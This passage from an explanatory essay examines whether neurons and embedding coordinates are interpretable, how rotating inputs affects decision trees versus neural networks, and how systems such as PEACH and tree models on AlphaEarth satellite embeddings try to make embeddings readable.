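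Cammarata says that the exact share depends on how weak activations are treated and how broadly "one thing" is defined, and he warns against relying too heavily on the number. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of the best models' internals is understood. Hilton could be right even if a high share of neurons can be named, since a person could name every part of a machine without knowing how the parts work together.

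People can agree on a pattern that isn't there, so a description is more convincing if it predicts something new. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions this way on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison was with random text, so even a vague description could do well. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

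Tigges and colleagues also found that strong activations matter most. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. As with the word intrusion test, the descriptions are most reliable at the extremes, so they don't show that a threshold near the middle of a neuron's range would have a clear meaning.

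This result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23. When loss was again allowed to rise by at most 2.9%, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they were explaining a single choice between two verb forms. Preserving all of a model's predictions takes far more. An explanation with 286,000 parts would be too long for anyone to read, even if every neuron had a clear name.

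Some of the apparent clarity may also come from the router in a mixture-of-experts model, such as the one Tigges and colleagues studied. The router sends each token to only a few of many MLP blocks, so a neuron in one block may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens instead. The check did not include the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of block depends much less on what the token is.

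### Looking at what a neuron contributes

Most attempts to name a neuron start from the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, instead examined what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to text about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, which connects inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention John.

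Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact was still spread over many neurons, and many of them usually had to be changed before the model got the fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

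They used the J-lens to translate a neuron's output into words. It estimates how small changes inside the model affect what comes later, and averages these effects over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and they developed a version that filters out much of it. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on how accurately the J-lens translates an output. The figure also describes single occasions, so it doesn't by itself show that a neuron has only one meaning overall.

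### Why an embedding's coordinates are different

These studies found readable neurons, which does not imply that the 768 coordinates of an embedding such as EmbeddingGemma's are also readable. The last matrix of the MLP block turns a neuron's activation, a single number, into a vector that generally has a nonzero value on every coordinate of the residual stream. The neuron that adds "John" therefore adds a direction, and a tree that tests one coordinate at a time would capture only a small part of it with each test. EmbeddingGemma's two final matrices then mix the coordinates further. Arora and colleagues found that a single matrix multiplication caused a hundredfold increase in the number of coordinates needed.

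An embedding may also have too few coordinates to give each concept its own. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that a well-trained transformer compresses many features into the residual stream by giving them almost perpendicular directions, but does not do this with its neurons. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream has a greater need for compression, and that compressing everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, a model's neurons can be readable even when its residual stream is not. An embedding has to fit everything it records about a passage into a fixed number of coordinates, so it faces a pressure to compress similar to the residual stream's. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 concepts to distinguish, at least 9,232 concepts would have no axis of their own under any rotation.

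## Experiments that rotate a tree's inputs

If a tree's accuracy depends on its input axes, rotating the inputs should usually make the tree less accurate. Researchers have tested this on tables of ordinary measurements, such as house prices and credit records. They multiply every row of the training and test data by the same orthogonal matrix Q, retrain the models, and compare the results with those for the original columns.

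### Learners that do not depend on the axes

A learning algorithm takes training inputs X with labels y and makes a prediction for a new input x. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, call an algorithm rotation-invariant if, for every orthogonal Q and every x,

prediction(xQ | XQ, y) = prediction(x | X, y)

If training involves random numbers, the two sides only need to have the same probability distribution.

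Word2vec is rotation-invariant in a different sense. Rotating its output vectors doesn't change the training loss, so their axes are arbitrary. Arbitrary axes can harm a tree, but not a rotation-invariant learner, which makes the same predictions whichever axes its inputs have.

The eight email messages show that a tree is not rotation-invariant. The rotation from the word2vec example turns the two columns into

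0.6 × links + 0.8 × uses of "free"

−0.8 × links + 0.6 × uses of "free"

On the first new column, every ordinary message has a value of 2.4 or less and every spam message has a value of 3.4 or more, so training stops after one test, with a threshold of 2.9. A new message with five links and no "free" has a value of 3.0 on this column, so the new tree classifies it as spam, although the original tree classifies it as ordinary. This rotation happened to make the tree smaller, but the remaining test mixes two quantities that a person would rather consider separately.

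A fully connected network is rotation-invariant if its first-layer weights start as independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero and gradient descent trains it. Each first-layer unit has a list of weights w, and the network uses the input only through the dot products w·x. If we rotate both the weights and the input, then

(wQ)·(xQ) = w·x

so the network computes the same output. Starting from the rotated weights is just as likely as starting from the original ones, because this distribution looks the same in every direction. In each training step, gradient descent changes w by a multiple of x, and the size of that multiple depends on x only through the dot products. If the inputs are rotated, the change in the weights is therefore rotated too. The two networks stay rotated copies of each other throughout training, and their predictions always match.

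This argument fails for Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. In practice, most networks use Adam or a similar optimizer, so they are only approximately rotation-invariant.

### Rotating tables of measurements

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux ran the best-known version of the experiment in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022). They collected 45 data sets whose columns measured different kinds of things, which ruled out images. They left out data sets on which a linear model did almost as well as more complex models, and limited the main comparison to 10,000 training examples per data set.

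The researchers compared three tree ensembles with four neural networks. The ensembles were a random forest, gradient boosting and XGBoost, a popular boosting program. The networks were a plain multilayer perceptron, a ResNet (a similar network with shortcuts between layers) and two transformers designed for tables. For each model on each data set, they tried about 400 random combinations of settings. The tree ensembles were more accurate on average, however many combinations they tried. Newer models for tables have since overtaken boosted trees on many tasks, but the rotation experiment still helps explain why the trees did well.

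For that experiment, Grinsztajn and colleagues used the 15 classification data sets with only numerical columns. They transformed each column to follow a bell curve, then applied random rotations. The ResNet's accuracy hardly changed, but the tree ensembles lost so much accuracy that the ranking reversed, with the networks now ahead.

FT-Transformer also lost accuracy after rotation and fell behind the ResNet. It processes each column separately before combining them, so its predictions depend on the axes too. Rotation therefore harms models that rely on individual columns, whether or not they are trees.

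### Useless columns

Tables often contain columns that barely help predict the answer. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that removing up to half of the columns, starting with the least important, barely changed the accuracy of gradient boosting. Adding columns of random numbers lowered the accuracy of the ResNet more than that of the trees, and removing unimportant columns narrowed the gap between them.

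A tree can leave out a useless column by never splitting on it. Suppose a table has ten independent columns that follow bell curves, and the class is "yes" whenever the first is above zero. One threshold split classifies every case correctly. After a rotation that spreads the first column evenly over all ten new ones, only 10% of each new column's variance is useful signal, and the best single split is right only about 60% of the time. A rotation-invariant network is equally accurate before and after the rotation, but it has to learn which columns are useless even in the original table.

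If this explanation is right, rotation should hurt accuracy less when a table has fewer useless columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested this by removing the less important half of the columns before the rotation. Every model except the ResNet still lost accuracy, but less than with all the columns.

Useless columns explain only part of the trees' advantage. The networks were also worse at learning answers that change abruptly as an input changes. Trained on the two most important columns of an electricity data set, a random forest was 85% accurate and a network 80%, both with default settings. The forest had learned irregular patterns along the date column that the network missed. When the researchers smoothed out such patterns in the training labels, the trees' accuracy fell markedly, while the networks' barely changed.

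*Back to the Roots* (Finke, Hein and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly rotation and useless columns together can affect trees. The task was to find signs of a new particle in simulated particle collisions. The models had to learn to recognize 772 signal events among about 120,000 background events, without labels for the individual events. The four inputs were physical quantities, such as the mass of the lighter of two jets of particles.

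The researchers scored each model by the share of signal events it kept, divided by the square root of the share of background events it kept. For example, a model that keeps 30% of the signal and 0.04% of the background scores 0.3 / √0.0004 = 15, while random selection scores at most 1. Boosted trees scored at best 15 on the original inputs. Randomly rotating the inputs halved the trees' best score and lowered the network's by about 2. The researchers trained the network with Adam, which may explain part of its drop.

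| Inputs | Boosted trees | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Original columns, with five columns of noise | Still far better than chance | Best score below 4 |
| Rotated columns, with three columns of noise | No better than chance | Better than chance |

When the noise stayed in its own columns, the trees did better than chance even with 50 noise columns. Once a rotation had mixed the noise with the physics features, three noise columns were enough to reduce the trees to chance. This task is unusually difficult because it has so few signal events, so we shouldn't expect such a complete failure on an ordinary table. Some tree methods are also less sensitive to noise than others. With ten noise columns and no rotation, the boosting method that Finke and colleagues used kept much of its performance, but a random forest lost a lot.

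### The cost of ignoring the axes

A rotation-invariant network is not harmed by bad axes, but it also cannot take full advantage of good ones. According to Grinsztajn and colleagues, Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of examples a rotation-invariant learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. Warmuth and colleagues extended earlier results of this kind to problems with more examples than inputs.

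They considered a problem in which the label is simply the first of d inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The learner sees m × d examples. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value without noise, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. They proved that every rotation-invariant learner has an expected error of at least

((d − 1) / d) × σ² / (σ² + m)

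This is because a rotation-invariant learner does equally well on every rotated version of a problem. It cannot favour "the first input" over any other weighted sum of the inputs, so its error on this problem is at least as large as that of the best possible method for finding a weighted sum whose direction is completely unknown.

Suppose there are 1,024 inputs, the noise variance is 1 and m is 100, so the learner trains on 102,400 examples. The formula gives an error of at least 0.0099. Warmuth and colleagues also analysed a learner that is not rotation-invariant, in which larger weights can change faster. The weight on the first input soon grows large while the others stay near zero. They proved that this learner's error is at most about 0.0012 with a probability of 99%, and in simulations such learners had errors far below that bound.

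The lower bound assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in every direction, which is rarely true of real data. Also, the learners that beat the bound were not trees. The theorem therefore helps explain why the networks struggled with useless columns, but it does not prove that trees handle them well.

Warmuth and colleagues also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. An ordinary fully connected network classified 85% of the pictures correctly. So did a network in which each first-layer weight was the product of two numbers, a change that breaks rotation invariance. They then doubled the number of inputs by adding pixels of random noise. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 71%, while the other network's stayed at 85%.

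### Rotation and newer models for tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) introduced TabPFN, a transformer that learns from millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. They rotated the columns of small numerical data sets and compared TabPFN with a plain network and LightGBM, another boosting program. Rotation reduced LightGBM's accuracy the most, reduced TabPFN's slightly and did not affect the network's. They did not tune LightGBM or the network, so the test shows how each model responds to rotation but not which is best.

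For newer models of this type, rotation can even help when the columns come from an embedding. In *RoFE*, Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied an existing method that reduces an embedding to its principal components before passing it to a model such as TabICLv2. Some components vary far more than others, but the model rescales them all to the same variance, which gives weak, noisy components as much weight as strong ones. When there are few labelled examples, the rescaling can leave them all exactly the same distance apart, whatever their classes.

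Rotating the components before rescaling them mixes the strong ones with the weak ones, so the new columns have similar variances and the rescaling does little damage. On text embeddings with 10 to 100 labelled examples per class, this improved TabICLv2's score by 1.5 to 2.7 points out of 100. The gain disappeared when the model had the full training data. Qiao and colleagues rotated only the embedding columns, not the ordinary table columns.

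Trees don't get this benefit, because rescaling a column changes a tree's thresholds but not how it divides the cases. But some tree ensembles use rotation for another purpose. Qiao and colleagues cite Rotation Forest, a 2006 method that rotates the inputs before training its trees and combines the results over many rotations. Such an ensemble depends less on one set of axes, but its splits test weighted sums of the original columns, even when those columns have names.

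### From scrambled tables to embeddings

In the experiments on tables, trees were accurate partly because each column measured one thing, which also makes trees readable. Rotating the inputs removes both advantages.

A tree can be accurate as long as the useful information lies along the axes, but to understand the tree, a person must also know what the axes measure. Grinsztajn and colleagues kept some data sets whose column names were hidden, as long as the columns clearly measured different things. A tree can use such a column as well as any other, but a person can't say what the split is about.

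The rotation experiments are only indirect evidence about embeddings, because they start with good columns and scramble them, while a word2vec embedding may never have had good columns. To test an embedding directly, we could train trees on it and on many randomly rotated copies. If its axes are arbitrary, trees trained on the original should do about as well as trees trained on a typical copy. If they do clearly better, the original axes must contain something useful to a tree, even if nobody can say what it is.

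Another approach is to give the same embedding to different kinds of models, as Qiao and colleagues did on 20 text classification tasks, including wine reviews and fake job advertisements. They used two text encoders, ELECTRA and E5, and tested each embedding alone and together with each dataset's ordinary columns. Their tree-based model was CatBoost, a boosting program. The table gives the average scores with 100 labelled examples per class, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect score is 100.

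| Inputs | CatBoost | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA embedding | 69.7 | 73.5 | 72.1 |
| E5 embedding | 74.5 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| ELECTRA embedding and table columns | 78.9 | 76.3 | 74.1 |
| E5 embedding and table columns | 81.3 | 77.8 | 76.5 |

With the embeddings alone, CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, did worse than a simple linear model. With the table columns added, it did better than both other models. The added columns raised CatBoost's score by 9.2 points with ELECTRA and 6.8 with E5, but raised the other models' scores by less than 3. We would expect this if trees benefit most from columns that each measure one thing.

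The comparison is partly unfair to the trees because CatBoost received only 30 principal components of each embedding, while the other two models received all of its coordinates. Some of CatBoost's deficit may therefore come from the missing information rather than from the axes. The deficit also depends on the encoder and the amount of data. With E5 and 500 examples per class, logistic regression led by only 0.3 points. TabICLv2, which is not a tree model, also gained 6 to 8 points from the table columns, even without rotation.

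Boosted trees are not always less accurate than other models on embeddings. *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (2026) compares boosted trees, logistic regression and a neural network on the same graph embeddings. The trees scored 73.0 on the better of two embeddings, compared with 72.0 for logistic regression and 72.1 for the network, although the trees' probability estimates were slightly less accurate. The trees and logistic regression practically tied when a simpler set of statistics replaced the embeddings. The differences are small, and the embeddings represent graphs rather than texts.

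## Systems that train trees on embeddings

Some researchers train trees on embeddings, hoping to combine what a neural network has learned about language with a tree's readable steps. Two systems from 2024 use words to make such a tree readable. Gan and colleagues name each embedding coordinate after a word, and PEACH draws a word cloud at each node.

### Writing stories with trees

Gan and colleagues built a language model out of trees that writes text one word at a time. It represents each word as a word2vec vector of 100 numbers. To choose the next word, it averages the vectors of the words so far, giving exponentially less weight to earlier words. XGBoost takes this average and predicts a vector for the next word. The program then adds the word with the nearest vector to the passage and repeats.

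The leaves of these trees therefore hold numbers rather than words. The program adds these numbers across the trees, then looks up the sum's nearest neighbour to get a word. So both the input and the output of the trees are embeddings.

The researchers trained the model on 147,273 short children's stories from the TinyStories collection. GPT-4 wrote 100 story beginnings, such as "Kitty found a bright, lost treasure", and graded the model's continuations. The ensemble, with about 0.3 million nodes, did better than a transformer with about a million parameters. In one example, the trees continued "Once upon a time" with a few sentences about a girl named Lily who sees a big tree in the garden. GPT-4 gave this 9 out of 10 for grammar, 7 for consistency and 4 for creativity.

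Gan and colleagues also tested the trees on four reasoning tasks: evaluating logical expressions, deciding whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point, working out who is telling the truth, and judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They used plain word vectors and also vectors from GPT-2, an early transformer. With the GPT-2 vectors, the trees did about as well as InstructGPT and PaLM-540B, which are far larger. But the researchers had trained the trees for these tasks, while the two larger models were general models.

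The choice of vectors matters because averaging word vectors loses most of the word order. "True and not False" is true and "False and not True" is false, but they contain the same four words, so their averages differ only because of the weights. A transformer's vectors already depend on word order, so when a tree uses them, a network has already partly solved the problem.

The paper's theorems concern a different kind of input, in which the tree sees the vectors of the most recent words side by side and so can test the word in a particular position. A single tree needs exponentially many leaves to compute parity in one step, but a small tree can do it by outputting "even" or "odd" after each bit and using that output in the next step. Each step is then short enough to read. These results show only that suitable trees exist, and Gan and colleagues say that the results do not prove anything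 about learning such trees from data.

### Twenty words as axes

Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a tree on word2vec vectors is hard to interpret, because individual coordinates may not mean anything when the embedding method is rotation-invariant.

Their solution is to replace the 100 coordinates with 20 new ones that have names. They sort the vectors of more than 16,000 words into 20 clusters and choose the word closest to the centre of each cluster to represent it. The representatives include "lily", "park", "forest", "because" and "lifestyle". If x₁ to x₂₀ are the vectors of these words, the program describes any other word x by the 20 numbers z₁ to z₂₀ that minimize

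‖z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ + … + z₂₀x₂₀ − x‖²

This least-squares fit rewrites each word as the closest possible mixture of the 20 representatives. "Lily" gets a 1 on its own coordinate and 0 on the others. Gan and colleagues conclude that a split on the "lily" coordinate tests whether a word similar to "lily" appears in the sentence.

Some clusters are easy to recognize, such as one in the published plot that includes "beach", "playground", "mall" and "hotel". Others are less clear, such as a group that includes "lynn", "barry", "pleasantly", "before" and "giftedness". The new vectors also lose any part of the original that can't be built from the 20 representatives. A vector pointing in a random direction would keep only about a fifth of its squared length. Real word vectors probably keep more, because the clusters are fitted to the data.

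The appendix also describes another way to compute the new coordinates, QR decomposition, which uses the cluster centres instead of the representative words. The direction of the first centre becomes the first axis. The program then removes from the second centre the part that lies along the first axis, and the direction of the remainder becomes the second axis. It repeats this with the remaining centres until it has 20 axes at right angles to one another. A word's coordinates are its dot products with these axes.

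The two methods can give very different numbers. Suppose there are only two clusters, represented by "lily" and "they", and each representative lies exactly at its cluster's centre. The table shows the "lily" coordinate of four words, using invented vectors. For QR, the result also depends on which cluster comes first.

| Word | Vector | Least squares | QR, "lily" first | QR, "they" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
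| lily | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| they | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| she | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.47 | 0.6 | −0.28 |
| tom | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

Only the column where "lily" comes first measures how similar each word is to "lily". In the least-squares column, "she" has a negative value although its cosine similarity to "lily" is 0.6, and "tom" has a higher value than "lily". This happens because "lily" and "they" have similar vectors. The fit describes "tom" as a large amount of "lily" minus some "they". With real vectors the effect may be smaller, but it occurs whenever the representatives are not at right angles.

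A tree's decisions depend on which of these columns it uses. The split "lily coordinate > 0.5" puts "she" and "they" on the "yes" side in the fourth column and on the "no" side in the others. A reader who sees "lily" at a node would need to know which recipe produced it.

The plot of the clusters can't establish what the labels mean either, because it shows which words lie closest to each cluster centre, while a split depends on which words have high values on the coordinate. These can be different words, as "tom" shows. A word intrusion test on the 20 new coordinates would be a more direct check.

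### From a word to a passage

Because the tree's input is an average over the whole passage, words other than "lily" can raise or lower the "lily" coordinate, as Gan and colleagues point out. With the least-squares values from the table and equal weights, a passage consisting of "lily", "she" and "she" has a "lily" coordinate of (1 − 0.47 − 0.47) / 3 = 0.02, while a passage containing only "tom" has one of 1.6. A split at 0.5 would send the "tom" passage to the side that supposedly stands for "lily", and the passage containing "lily" to the other side.

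The weights make this worse for words that come early. In the paper's example prompt, "Lily and Tom loved to play together, and they found", "Lily" is the first of ten words. If each word counted 10% less than the one after it, "Lily" would have about 6% of the total weight and "found" about 15%.

Gan and colleagues drew 31 nodes of the first tree for this prompt, about one ten-thousandth of the ensemble's 0.3 million nodes. The later trees also contribute to the prediction, so a path through the first tree does not determine the next word. In another drawing of part of the ensemble, "Lily" labels three of the splits. Gan and colleagues find this reasonable because the name is common in the stories, but a label that fits the subject of the stories can look reasonable even if the split depends on something else. A better check would be to replace "Lily" with another word and see whether the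 passage takes a different branch.

The paper also doesn't label any of its scores as belonging to the readable version, which uses the 20-number vectors, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the names. Moving from 100 coordinates to 20 probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

### PEACH

*PEACH* (Cao, Han and Chung, 2024) aims to explain how a language model classifies documents. It fine-tunes a pretrained model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, training it further on labelled documents of the kind it will classify. It then takes one vector of 768 numbers from the fine-tuned model for each document.

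They then reduced the number of coordinates. In one version, the program takes the first coordinate and groups it with every other coordinate whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this with the remaining coordinates, then replaces each group with its average. They also tried k-means clustering and a small neural network. Most of their best results used between 31 and 90 features.

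A high correlation between two coordinates shows only that they rise and fall together, though Cao and colleagues take it as a sign that the two have similar meanings. Averaging 11 coordinates with no known meaning gives a feature that also has no known meaning, and a threshold on that average is an oblique split with equal weights on the 11 coordinates.

A decision tree or random forest then learns to classify documents from these averages. The table compares its accuracy with that of the fine-tuned model it is supposed to explain.

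| Model | Data set | Fine-tuned model | With PEACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Movie reviews, 2 classes | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| | BBC news, 5 classes | 0.959 | 0.947 |
| | Newsgroup posts, 20 classes | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| BERT | Movie reviews | 0.857 | 0.853 |
| | BBC news | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| | Newsgroup posts | 0.855 | 0.849 |
| ELMo | Movie reviews | 0.751 | 0.510 |
| | BBC news | 0.845 | 0.900 |
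| | Newsgroup posts | 0.537 | 0.164 |

With RoBERTa and BERT, little accuracy is lost. The paper's largest gain is for BERT on a set of questions, from 0.870 to 0.978. But BERT's fine-tuned score of 0.870 looks unusually low, since the other three transformers scored between 0.938 and 0.972. XLNet, another transformer, fell from 0.879 to 0.790 on the movie reviews.

ELMo, an older type of network, did much worse. The fine-tuned ELMo model classified 75.1% of the movie reviews correctly, but its tree classified only 51.0% correctly, hardly better than guessing. The network held useful information that the tree failed to use. Cao and colleagues present the tree as a picture of an unsuccessful embedding and point out that the word "amusing" appears on the negative side, but a confused word cloud in this tree is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned.

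Even equal accuracy doesn't show that the tree explains the network. RoBERTa was wrong on 13.3% of the movie reviews and its tree-based version on 12.8%. If they were never wrong about the same review, they would disagree on 26.1% of the reviews. To know how well the tree represents RoBERTa, we would need to know how often the two agree, but the paper compares their accuracies instead.

The trees shown to people also don't always produce the best scores. According to the appendix of *PEACH*, random forests scored highest on seven of the nine data sets, but Cao and colleagues recommend drawing a single tree because a forest has too many rules to display. On most data sets, the single tree scores a point or two lower. The gap is larger on medical abstracts with 23 classes, where the best single tree scored 0.566 and the best forest 0.651. Single trees can also be too large to read. The best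 one had seven rules for BBC news, 176 for the movie reviews and 702 for a larger set of movie reviews.

Short paths were enough for some tasks. Accuracy on the movie reviews was 0.869 with at most three tests per path, practically the same as with 15. Accuracy on BBC news rose from 0.806 with at most three tests to 0.975 with at most five.

### A word cloud describes the documents, not the test

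To make the tree readable, Cao and colleagues put a word cloud at each node. They remove common words such as "the" from the documents that pass through the node, then build the cloud from the 100 words with the highest TF-IDF scores. TF-IDF favours words that are frequent in some documents but rare in the collection as a whole.

This procedure does not use the split at that node. Every document passes through the root, so the root's cloud would be the same if the tree tested a different coordinate or used a different threshold there. The split affects only the clouds further down, because it determines which documents reach them.

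The spam tree from the beginning shows how word clouds can mislead. Its first test is whether a message has more than two links. The word "free" appears five times in the four messages on one side and six times in the four on the other, so it would probably be prominent in both clouds and in the root's cloud, although the first test doesn't use it. No cloud can show the actual reason for the split, because a number of links isn't a word. An embedding coordinate could likewise track a text's length, its tone or a negation. "Amusing" could be common on the negative side of a tree because many reviewers wrote "not amusing".

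Comparing the word clouds of two branches can help a reader explore a collection of documents. In the BBC tree, business and technology articles stay together at the first split and separate later. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because many articles are about technology companies, which is plausible. But a word that is more common on one side may not have affected the coordinate. We could test whether it did by deleting the word, recomputing the embedding and checking whether the document changes sides.

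For a single document, PEACH highlights words that also occur in the word clouds on the document's path through the tree, as well as their dictionary synonyms. The highlighting doesn't measure whether those words influenced the network. Users can also filter the clouds to show only adjectives, or only names of places and organizations. In one review, words about the cast and the action disappear when the adjective filter is on. The filter changes the apparent reasons for the prediction, but not the tree, the path or the prediction itself.

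### The judges' preferences

Cao and colleagues asked 26 computer science students to compare PEACH with LIME and Anchor, two common methods for explaining single predictions. LIME repeatedly changes the words of a text and estimates how much each word affects the model's output. Anchor searches for a few words that almost always keep the prediction the same when the rest of the text changes. The students saw 75 samples from four data sets and chose the explanation they trusted more.

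| Data set | Preferred PEACH to LIME | Preferred PEACH to Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| Second set of movie reviews | 88.4% | 87.2% |
| Questions | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| BBC news | 84.6% | 85.3% |

The judges also agreed with one another, scoring between 0.71 and 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. So there is little doubt that these students preferred PEACH. Several said they liked being able to see the whole decision process.

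However, the study doesn't show that the judges understood the model better, because they did not have to find a mistake in the model or predict what it would do with a new document. In the driving study by Tambwekar and colleagues, people rated one format as more useful even though they made better predictions with another. The judges also saw PEACH's whole tree as well as the path for one document, while LIME and Anchor explain only one prediction at a time.

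Another limitation is that Cao and colleagues used only cases in which PEACH and the competing method gave the same prediction. This simplifies the comparison but leaves out the cases in which the tree and the original model disagree, where trusting the tree as an explanation would be a mistake.

A medical example in the paper has a similar problem. The researchers trained PEACH on chest X-ray reports using BERT and BiomedBERT, a version trained on medical papers. Accuracy on 250 test reports was 0.956 with BERT and 0.976 with BiomedBERT, a difference of five reports. They suggest that BiomedBERT's clearer word clouds could help doctors choose between models. But their examples are reports that BERT got wrong, and the accuracy figures already favour BiomedBERT. It would be more useful to know whether doctors could use the word clouds to find errors without being told the right answer.

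### The tree explains only the last step

In both systems, a network computes the embedding before the tree receives any input. If a report says "no evidence of pneumonia" and BERT encodes the negation incorrectly, the resulting vector may resemble that of a sick patient. The tree then outputs "disease" because a group average is above its threshold. A person can check this comparison and find it correct, because the mistake happened inside BERT.

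In PEACH, the network does an especially large share of the classification because it is fine-tuned. During fine-tuning, a linear layer learns to predict the class from the same 768-number vector that the tree later receives. With two classes, this layer is a single oblique split, so training arranges the vectors so that one plane separates most positive reviews from negative ones. This may be why a tree with three tests per path does as well as RoBERTa itself. The tree may largely reproduce the network's classification, and it can't show how the network produced it.

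Accuracy in Cao and colleagues' experiments depended mostly on the network, which the tree doesn't explain. When they kept the general method and changed the network, the score on newsgroup posts ranged from 0.164 with ELMo to 0.849 with BERT. When they compared three algorithms for growing single trees and three kinds of forest, the scores ranged only from 0.810 to 0.849.

Gan and colleagues' story writer relies on a much simpler network, since each word has one fixed vector. Even so, with 100 numbers for each of more than 16,000 words, the vectors contain at least 1.6 million learned numbers, while the trees have 0.3 million nodes. The vectors determine which words count as similar, both when the trees process a passage and when the program converts their output into a word.

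If a person only wants to check the last step, a tree trained on an unreadable embedding is still an improvement over an unreadable classifier trained on it. For example, the tree can show that two classes separate early or that a decision was close to a threshold. But using a tree for the last step does not make the whole system interpretable.

### Forests on satellite embeddings

People already use trees on embeddings to map land. Google publishes an embedding with 64 coordinates, named A00 to A63, for each 10-metre square of land and shallow water for every year from 2017 to 2024. Its AlphaEarth Foundations model computes the embeddings from satellite images, radar and other measurements. Google describes them as well suited to "tree-based classifiers", but each test in a tree uses only one coordinate, and Google warns that the coordinates are "not independently interpretable" and that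 users should use all of them together.

In a typical use, UN-SPIDER's *Urban Tree Canopy and Impervious Surface Mapping* trains a random forest of 75 decision trees on the 64 embedding coordinates to map trees, grass, bare soil and paved surfaces in Los Angeles County, with 200 sample points per category. Much of the appeal is that the user doesn't have to remove clouds from images or design features.

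In *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared these embeddings with named features such as rainfall, temperature and plant greenness. They trained random forests and XGBoost models, each with 200 trees, to predict crop yields in US counties. The table gives R² for the random forests. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average yield.

| Test | Embedding | Named features |
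|---|---|---|
| Corn, a year not used in training | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Corn, trained in the east and tested in the west | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Soybeans, trained in the east and tested in the west | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Soybeans, trained in the US and tested in Argentina | −2.13 | 0.27 |

In the regions where they were trained, models using the embedding did as well as models using the named features. In new regions they often failed, although forests trained in the east and tested in the west detected cover crops slightly better with the embedding than with named features. Ma and colleagues suggest that the embedding may contain too much location-specific information, partly because AlphaEarth also learned from elevation data and from Wikipedia articles about particular locations.

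This was hard to foresee by inspecting the forests. With named features, a measure of chlorophyll was the most useful input for predicting corn yields, which makes sense to an agronomist. With the embedding, A05 was by far the most important input, and Ma and colleagues don't know what it means. If A05 had a known meaning that depended heavily on location, someone could have anticipated trouble in a new region. The important coordinates also differed greatly between corn and soybeans, whereas the important named features were similar.

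Other researchers have found AlphaEarth's coordinates partly interpretable. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* by Garcés-Gómez (2026) reports that 2 to 12 of the 64 coordinates, depending on the type of land, are enough to keep 98% of the original classification accuracy. Some coordinates were mainly useful for one type of land. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which single coordinates correlated with known properties of the land. The whole embedding was much more informative, predicting 14 of 26 environmental variables with an R² above 0.90.

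El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026) measured some of these relationships in Morocco in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*. Coordinate A49 had a rank correlation of about 0.72 with a standard measure of green vegetation, and A38 had one of −0.72 with a measure of moisture. TabPFN, the transformer for tables, outperformed the study's two boosted-tree programs at classifying farmland. It was 91% accurate with the embedding and 93% accurate with named measurements taken over time.

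These correlations are high for single coordinates. If the axes were arbitrary and the data varied equally in all directions, the best of 64 coordinates would typically have a correlation of only about 0.3 with a given property. But fields in one country are unlikely to vary equally in all directions, and if they differ mostly in how green they are, many coordinates could track greenness even after a random rotation. Repeating the measurements on randomly rotated embeddings would help show whether the high correlations come from the choice of axes or from uneven variation in the data.

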